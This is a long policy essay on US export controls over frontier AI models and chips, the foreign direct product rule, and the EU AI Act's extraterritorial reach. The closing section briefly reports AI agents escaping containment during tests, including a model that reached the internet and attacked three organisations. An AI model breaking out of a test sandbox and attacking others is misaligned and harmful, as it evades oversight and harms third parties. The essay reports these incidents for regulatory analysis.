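Model weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself, and a company that lets a foreign engineer copy them has plainly released it. But customers never receive the weights of a hosted model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the lab's foreign staff. Rozenshtein worries that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. BIS also had no general control on weights to rely on, because the Trump administration had dropped the Biden-era one in 2025.

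A model's answers might also count as technology under the EAR. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone, the code could be information needed to use an item the EAR already covers, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to that user. This theory avoids the argument about access, but it fits the order poorly. Lutnick restricted the models, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make or use. Rozenshtein adds that dangerous answers would justify a ban on all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was in dispute.

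That leaves access to the running model, which is what the order restricted. Here the government's case looks weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a user who sends a prompt sees none of the weights, architecture or source code, and so receives no technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. All three were still on the bureau's website when the order arrived. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

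The government's best reply is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities this way, so access can leak some of what the weights contain. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The comparison is good but imperfect, because labs distil models routinely and at scale. Still, the order banned even a single prompt, far fewer than distillation needs.

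### Whether the cited provisions fit

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for that concern. But the order applied to every foreign person, so a Danish student in Copenhagen needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The firm knew of no precedent for an order that broad.

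The government could argue that the ban had to cover everyone because a spy could claim to be Danish and Anthropic could not check. That is a reasonable argument for a ban of a few days while the company built better checks. If it also justified a permanent ban, the regulation's list of countries would have very little effect.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide order better, but it poses a procedural difficulty. The next paragraph of the statute calls for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and the members of Congress asked whether Commerce had done so before it treated two named products as an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed in his July testimony that no interagency review had taken place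 and said that none was required. He was describing "is informed" letters in general, so what he said may not apply to § 4817.

The EAR also exempt published technology and software, meaning what a company has made available to the public without restricting its further spread (§ 734.7). According to the Harvard essay, this gives Anthropic a plausible defence for Fable 5, which was on general sale. If letting people use Fable 5 releases the model to them, then Anthropic had arguably released it to the public on 9 June, and public software is exempt; if use releases nothing, there was no export. The government would answer that Anthropic restricts its service heavily and bars users in China, so it had never published anything in the required sense. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, so the exception could not apply to it.

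The published-software exception reflects a concern for free speech, and a challenger could also argue from the First Amendment directly. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may still regulate what code does if the government's interest is important enough. A court might treat a model's answers as speech that Americans have a right to receive, but the order did not target any message, and a judge would probably give weight to its security purpose. A challenger could also argue that models and their outputs are "informational materials", which are exempt from the president's emergency economic powers, but Lutnick used a different statute that has no such exemption.

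Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay agree more than their headlines suggest. In both accounts, the rules cover weights, but it is doubtful that remote use is an export. Only the Harvard essay could draw on the published letter, which restricted use by every foreigner. Given that wording, the doubts are more persuasive than the case for treating remote use as an export. A narrower order that named particular countries and covered the weights would have had a much stronger legal basis and left almost every customer connected.

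### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the limits of the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the order during the case.

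A week later the controls had ended, and Legion dropped the suit. Legion's lawyers confirmed this at the end of July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether the order was legal, so Commerce can make the same argument again.

Legion would have had a hard case to win. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its requirement of public notice and comment and its provision that lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A challenger can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power that Congress gave it, but the *ultra vires* test is demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a spinning mill in Xinjiang argued that Commerce had no power to blacklist it for forced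 labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the mill was unlikely to meet that test.

Legion's argument was stronger than the mill's in one respect, because BIS's published opinions contradicted the order. But a judge who thought the law merely unclear would probably have let the order stand. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling, but it was preparing to go public and had good reason to settle.

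### Speed without a standard

As a way to stop a dangerous product, the order was very effective. It came three days after release, and by the end of that evening neither model was available in any country, including through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. California took until November to sue OpenAI over an accident in the summer. A government would want to act as fast as the June order did if a model were helping someone attack a power grid.

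The order was fast partly because Commerce skipped steps that might have shown whether it was needed. There is no published standard for how serious a flaw must be to justify an order. Anthropic had no chance to respond to the evidence in writing, and Kessler told Congress that another part of the department was responsible for assessing the risk. A later check of the facts largely supported Anthropic, but in the meantime the companies and allied governments that used the models to defend their networks had lost access to them.

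Without a standard, it is also hard to rule out that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against the idea that officials were concerned only with Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

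Such orders can also undermine safety. A company that could lose its newest model because a partner reported a flaw has less reason to invite partners to test it. Anthropic responded by widening outside testing, but under the threat of a second order. A lab that expected no deal might prefer not to learn about its model's flaws.

The worldwide shutdown was also partly an accident. Commerce had restricted only foreigners' access, and Americans lost the models because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A lab that verified its customers' citizenship could comply with a similar order and keep its model running for more than 300 million Americans. That might be tolerable if the concern is foreign spies, but it would do little about an American criminal and nothing about a model that was itself behaving dangerously.

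For the same reason, a licence requirement cannot stop a lab from training a model or using it internally. Commerce could forbid the lab to send the weights to a data centre in Norway, or to let foreign staff work with them. Losing the foreign staff would slow most frontier labs badly, because many of their researchers are not American. But the remaining staff could keep training the model in Texas and use it to help build its successor without exporting anything. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover both training and internal use.

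### What happens if the lab has moved

Anthropic's incorporation in Delaware played almost no part in the order. The EAR apply based on the item and the place it leaves from, and Commerce could act because American staff had built the models in the United States and were serving them from there. A French lab that trained a model in Texas could receive the same letter, as could Anthropic if it became an Irish company but kept its offices in San Francisco.

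Reincorporation could even make the lab's position worse. The EAR defines foreign persons to include companies not incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there. If a letter covered the lab's technology, an Irish parent might therefore need a licence to receive it from its own engineers in California.

Moving the engineers and computers to Ireland would matter much more. The existing models would still be of American origin, and Commerce could forbid the export of their weights to Dublin if its letter arrived before the weights left. Re-exports from Ireland would also remain under the EAR, although BIS officials could not go to Dublin to check. A new model trained from scratch in Ireland would not be of American origin, so an order like the one in June would cover it only if it depended closely enough on American technology.

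## Reaching foreign-made chips and models through American technology

A model that an Irish company trains in Ireland is not of American origin, but American export law probably covers the chips that trained it. Most frontier labs use processors designed by Nvidia, Google or Amazon, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them with American software and machines. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over such chips regardless of who designs them or where they are made. Because the rule applies to the inputs to AI, it can affect a lab with no American charter, office or customers.

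This power is harder to justify under international law than power over American companies, because a state has no clear authority based on territory, nationality or domestic effects over goods that its technology helped to make.

### How American law covers a chip made in Taiwan

The rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.9, has several versions with the same structure. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* distinguishes whether the export regulations cover a foreign-made item at all from whether a particular shipment of it needs a licence.

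Suppose a British company designs a powerful AI chip in Cambridge and has it made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. BIS first looks at how the chip was made. The regulations can cover it if it is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology. The British engineers almost certainly used design software from Cadence or Synopsys, and TSMC's production lines include machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. All four suppliers are American, and one such input is enough. The chip must also be powerful enough to appear on the American list of advanced computing items.

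BIS then asks where the chip is going, or to whom. For advanced chips, the clause in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers "any location worldwide", so this test excludes nobody. Other versions of the test are narrower. One covers a less powerful foreign-made part only if the seller knows it is for a supercomputer in China or Macau, and another only if a particular blacklisted company is involved in the sale.

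A chip that meets both tests has the same legal status as one made in Texas, so the ordinary licence rules apply to it. The British company could send its chip to a lab in Paris without a licence, but not to DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

The older de minimis rule counts American content instead. It covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Cuba. Under BIS's instructions for the calculation, an American part counts only if it would need a licence to go to the same destination by itself. If the British company's finished circuit board sells for $20,000 and contains $600 of controlled American parts, the share is 3 per cent and the de minimis rule does not apply. The design software and factory machines that bring the chip under the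 foreign direct product rule are left out of this calculation because they are not inside the product.

For a few products, such as certain machines that print circuits onto silicon, BIS has set the permitted American share at zero. Even one controlled American part brings such a machine under the regulations, unless the country that first exports it has its own controls on the same machine. Japan has had such controls since July 2023, according to a note in BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*.

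### From Huawei to every advanced chip

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Huawei kept having TSMC make the chips it designed, because they contained too little American content for the de minimis rule to cover. In 2020 BIS added a footnote to Huawei's entries. Foreign companies now needed a licence to supply any chip made with specified American technology if Huawei was the buyer, a middleman or the final user. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. Although TSMC was not an American company, it could not replace its American machines or do without its American customers.

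The hard-drive maker Seagate kept selling to Huawei, contending that the rule did not cover drives it made abroad. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million to settle the case. Seagate's parent company is incorporated in Ireland, but BIS did not need to rely on incorporation because its authority came from how Seagate made the drives, and it could collect from the group's Californian company.

In February 2022, BIS gathered the different versions of the rule into one section, and after the invasion of Ukraine it added versions for Russia and Belarus. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, from October 2022, added versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers in China. In December 2024, BIS added another for the machines that make advanced chips.

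The rule works only if manufacturers know who their customers are. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not then on the Entity List. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks required of chip factories and packaging companies. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip is meant for AI data centres unless specified evidence shows otherwise, such as a low transistor count confirmed by an approved packaging company.

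### The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on weights

The Biden administration tried to extend the system to models a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country. It would have exempted most sales to 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. China and Russia would have remained barred, and most other countries would have had quotas, which approved data-centre operators could exceed.

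The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. A foreign direct product provision extended the control to weights produced abroad on advanced chips that American law already covered. A lab in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed an American licence to send its own weights to another country. A lab headquartered in France, a partner country, would have been largely exempt.

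BIS wanted to control chips and weights together because each can substitute for the other. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model could still run one if somebody sent it the weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, buyers and countries would also get the most advanced American models and the chips to train them under the rule, in return for accepting certain safety and security measures.

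Most of the duties were due to start on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the requirements would burden companies and stifle American innovation, and that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The diplomatic objection was serious, since Poland, Switzerland and Israel were among the countries with quotas. The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

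BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips. BIS therefore still claims authority over a Taiwanese-made chip in Paris, but no longer lists the weights that a lab trains on it.

### The rules in force in late 2026

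In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to send certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. This opened a route for exports of Nvidia's H200, a processor one generation behind its Blackwell chips. In May, BIS confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when it receives them elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The requirement covers Alibaba, which has a Cayman Islands parent but its headquarters in China.

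The third measure, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre abroad that will rent a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies. It also adds a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS thinks the risk of chips being passed on is high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the seller files reports.

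| Buyer of a top-end chip made in Taiwan | Licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| French lab with a data centre near Paris | No |
| Brazilian cloud company | Yes, because of the country |
| American lab's data centre in Brazil | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| Alibaba's cloud company in Singapore | Yes, because of its Chinese headquarters as well as the country |
| Norwegian data centre that rents thousands of chips to DeepSeek | Yes, because of the use |

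Congress may soon replace some of BIS's discretion with statute. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, backed them on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

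- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote use of chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would require American permission to service restricted machines in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls first.

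### Putting safety duties into a chip licence

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and a buyer who needs the chips has a strong reason to agree. A safety condition could require the data centre or lab that receives the chips to report incidents, protect its model weights or let outsiders test its models.

Existing approvals contain similar terms. Under BIS's validated end-user programme, an approved data centre can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but it has to keep records, report to BIS and allow American officials to review the site. In November 2025, Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 top-end Nvidia chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. The January 2026 conditions for China, printed in the Federal Register, require the buyer to screen its customers and keep unauthorised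 parties from using the chips remotely. They also cap total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States.

These terms cover who may use the chips and how well the buyer guards them, but not what a model trained on them can do. Testing models would not require a new institution, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which checked Anthropic's safeguards during the dispute over the June 2026 order, belongs to the same department as BIS. Anthropic's commitments in that dispute show that a lab will accept testing in exchange for relief from an export control.

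Suppose a Brazilian cloud company orders 20,000 top-end chips for a local lab that plans to train a frontier model. BIS could grant the licence on these terms:

- The cloud company must tell BIS before any customer starts a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations.
- It may host a run of more than 10²⁶ operations only if the customer lets government testers examine the model before anyone uses it, inside the company or outside.
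- The lab must store its weights under agreed security rules, and the cloud company must report any theft or loss of control within 72 hours.
- American officials may inspect the site.

The cloud company holds the licence, so it would have to pass the terms on to the lab by contract. If the lab broke them, BIS could fine the cloud company up to twice the value of the sale. At $40,000 a chip, that would be $1.6 billion. BIS might struggle to collect the fine in Brazil, but it could refuse the company further chips and put the lab on the Entity List. Most labs need new chips every few years, so that threat would still matter after the first delivery. However, BIS could not switch off the chips already in Brazil, so the licence terms would be a poor tool for an emergency.

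The statute behind the export regulations allows controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy. Requiring tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking would fit those purposes well, but a duty to prevent ordinary consumer harm would not.

The method would also cover some labs much better than others. The French lab in the table needs no licence, so BIS has nothing to attach a condition to. To cover it, BIS would have to require licences for allies again, and allied governments would probably object, as they did in 2025. BIS could reduce the objections by requiring a licence only for very large purchases, such as 100,000 chips, which few companies make. Licence conditions would constrain American labs even less, because chips used in Texas never leave the country and the November rule exempts the labs' data centres in Brazil. Unless Congress also passed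 a domestic safety law, a Brazilian lab would have stricter obligations under American law than OpenAI.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

A licence condition binds only those who apply for a licence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Even 20,000 smuggled chips would be enough to train a capable model that no American tester would see.

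Location tracking could make smuggling harder. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Tracking would also help enforce safety conditions, since an inspector could check that licensed chips were still in the licensed building, though it would not reveal what the chips were computing.

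Labs can also rent chips that export controls bar them from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully use advanced chips in Malaysia, for example, as long as the chips' owner had no Chinese parent company. The November rule leaves that opinion partly in place and restricts the chips instead. An operator abroad that knows it will rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs a licence to receive the chips or to change their use. Operators that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS also suggests that some earlier rentals were already unlawful, a position that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

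The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 H200 chips, which would need more than two years at full speed to carry out 10²⁶ operations. The limit is therefore strict enough to prevent frontier training at a single site. Linked data centres count as one site, but a customer could stay below the limit at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, but well for running many small experiments or collecting answers from an American model to train a Chinese one.

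Chips that stay in the United States are a separate problem, because renting them out involves no export of hardware. A bipartisan House bill from June 2026 would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers are using American data centres to train models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). These checks would also help a safety regulator by showing which foreign labs were training large models in the United States.

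### China's own chips and the allies' machines

The rule becomes less effective as China learns to make chips without American help. In August 2023, three years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced Chinese-made processor, and it now sells AI chips. The Chinese lab Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. BIS may be right about the law, but it cannot enforce the rule against a Chinese lab that buys its chips in China and does no business with American companies.

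Chinese chips remain scarcer and slower than Nvidia's, partly because China lacks the best machines for making them. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The United States could claim authority over many ASML machines because they contain American parts, but BIS has usually exempted countries that adopt similar controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments can inspect the factories, talk to the engineers and stop a shipment at the port, which American officials cannot do without their consent.

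Those governments have their own interests. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, and *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes the prospect of renewed American pressure on the company to sell less there. Beijing objected to the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If Washington also used chip licences to impose AI safety duties on European labs, allied governments would have another reason to resist. Taiwan has more reason to cooperate because it relies on American military support, and in June 2025 it put Huawei on its own export blacklist.

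### Proving that American chips trained a model

A future administration could restore the control on foreign-made weights, but it would have to prove which processors a lab had used to make them. The weights themselves contain no reliable record of this. Officials would need purchase records, data-centre logs or testimony from the engineers, and a lab in Hangzhou would supply none of these. The best source would probably be a foreign data centre that had agreed to keep records in exchange for its chips.

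Many models are also developed with a mix of American and foreign technology. A lab might do the main training run on Huawei chips, rent Nvidia chips in another country for later training, and use an American model's answers as training data. BIS would have to decide how much of that work makes the model a product of American technology. A rule could count only the operations on covered chips and apply above a fixed number, such as 10²⁶. Labs would then have a reason to move just enough work onto other chips to stay below it.

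The AI Diffusion Rule exempted models whose weights were already public, so it would not have restricted the open models that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish, even if officials had proved that the companies trained all of them on smuggled Nvidia chips.

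## Using access to the market instead of home jurisdiction

A government can set conditions for selling to its people even when a lab is incorporated elsewhere and the government doesn't control its chips. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach. Its AI Act covers American and Chinese labs that offer models in Europe, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine them. How much such rules change a lab's conduct outside Europe depends largely on how easily the lab can treat European customers differently.

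### When companies follow European rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article. She argued that one jurisdiction can set rules for the world without a treaty if it has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for that market, a condition she called non-divisibility.

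The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so it meets the market-size condition. Alphabet earns a little under a third of its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. But a lab short of computing power can sell the capacity that served Europe to customers elsewhere, so losing Europe costs it less than the full value of its European sales.

Enforcement capacity is a weaker point. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, but each of the largest labs employs thousands of people.

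A company that wants one worldwide policy has to satisfy the strictest government whose market it serves. For many frontier duties, that is now the EU. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend a model's internal use, labs would follow US law on that point and the EU rule would add little.

Companies can't easily escape a rule about selling to European consumers, because those consumers won't move elsewhere. But companies can train models and do internal research anywhere, and the leading labs already do most of both outside the EU.

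Non-divisibility varies from one duty to the next:

| Duty under the AI Act | Could a lab confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Only partly: the same weights serve everyone, but the lab could release elsewhere before it finished the tests |
| Protecting the weights | No, because a thief can steal any copy |
| Publishing a summary of training data | No, because anyone can read it |
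| Reporting serious incidents | Yes, because the reports go to European officials |
| Filtering or labelling answers | Yes, by checking where the user is |
| Withdrawing a model | Yes, by blocking European accounts |

Bradford separates this de facto effect, in which companies change their conduct, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. A lab that left the European market could drop the practices it had adopted for Europe, but a law that another country had copied would still bind it there. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. The act closely resembles the EU's law, though this does not prove copying. Korea's fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000.

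### How the AI Act covers a lab with no European company

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A Texas lab that opens a free chatbot to Germans is therefore covered even if it has no office, server or employee in Europe.

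The EU AI Act requires a lab from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, in writing, before releasing a model in Europe. The representative checks that the lab has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think that the lab is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

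The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American laws. The Commission can also designate a model below that line because of its abilities. Providers of these models have four extra duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use.
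- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, which would include a data centre in Texas.

A lab can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice. If it doesn't follow the Code, it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

When the Commission suspects a violation, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined.

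A recall under the Act covers the European market, so a lab could comply by blocking accounts in the 27 member states while still serving users in London and New York. The June 2026 export order, by contrast, took two models offline everywhere.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or migration control, and banned some further uses. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendments did not change the Article 55 duties or the Commission's investigative powers.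 They also made the AI Office the only supervisor of products built on the provider's own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains, so the office supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model it runs on.

### What a fine could amount to

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3 per cent of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, $4 billion of it from Europe, could therefore be fined up to $600 million, or 15 per cent of its European sales. A lab fined $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act for defying an emergency order would take two months to owe as much. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was a little over $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. The €15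 million figure matters only for companies with revenue below €500 million.

The Commission seldom imposes fines close to the legal maximum. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. The fine was less than 0.2 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue.

The European Commission can collect a fine only from a company with money it can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries and European customers who owe them money. DeepSeek has no known European office. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked its app in January 2025, Italians could still download the weights of its models.

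### Signing, refusing and staying away

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese lab was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Meta must still comply with the Act, but by refusing to sign it gave up the easiest way to show that it does.

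The signatures on the EU's Code of Practice are weak evidence that the AI Act has a worldwide effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by the middle of 2024, before any European duty applied to them, so they would probably test their models even without the EU's rules. The Act still makes it harder for a signatory to stop, because a lab that dropped its framework would have to explain to the AI Office how else it met Article 55. A single round of testing before release benefits users outside the EU as much as those inside it.

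Europe's transparency rules, which began in August 2026, have had visible results. OpenAI said that it publishes summaries of its training data to comply, and Anthropic plans to offer a tool that detects its watermarked text, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Anyone in the world can read the summaries. A company could watermark text only for users in Europe, but it might find it simpler to mark everyone's.

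Labs have often chosen to release products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in Europe until the end of February 2025. Most of the delays with known reasons were due to privacy or competition law, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. In these cases Europe eventually received much the same product.

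Italy is the clearest example of a lab limiting some changes to one market and making others more widely. In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In the same week OpenAI gave users everywhere a switch to keep their chats out of training, though it had several reasons for that change.

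Some companies exclude Europeans through their licences. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, two families of open models, do not grant people living in the EU, or companies based there, rights to the versions that handle images. Tencent, a Chinese company, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for its Hunyuan models. People in the EU can still find the files, but the exclusion protects the developer. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. That firm must then meet the safety duties for a model it did not train and may be unable to test properly.

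No leading American lab has left Europe altogether. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

In a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would have both a de facto and a de jure effect. They thought the de facto effect was most likely among large American companies selling high-risk systems. Nobody can check that prediction yet, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028. The report addressed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, but its reasoning also applies to them. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that splitting a product costs more the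 earlier in its development the two versions must diverge, and training comes very early. On the evidence so far, their forecast fits duties on training and testing better than duties on finished products, which labs have been willing to delay or withhold.

### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's first cases concern agents that escaped during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business press article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Reuters reported that Commission officials were talking to both labs by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue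 AI agent hacks*).

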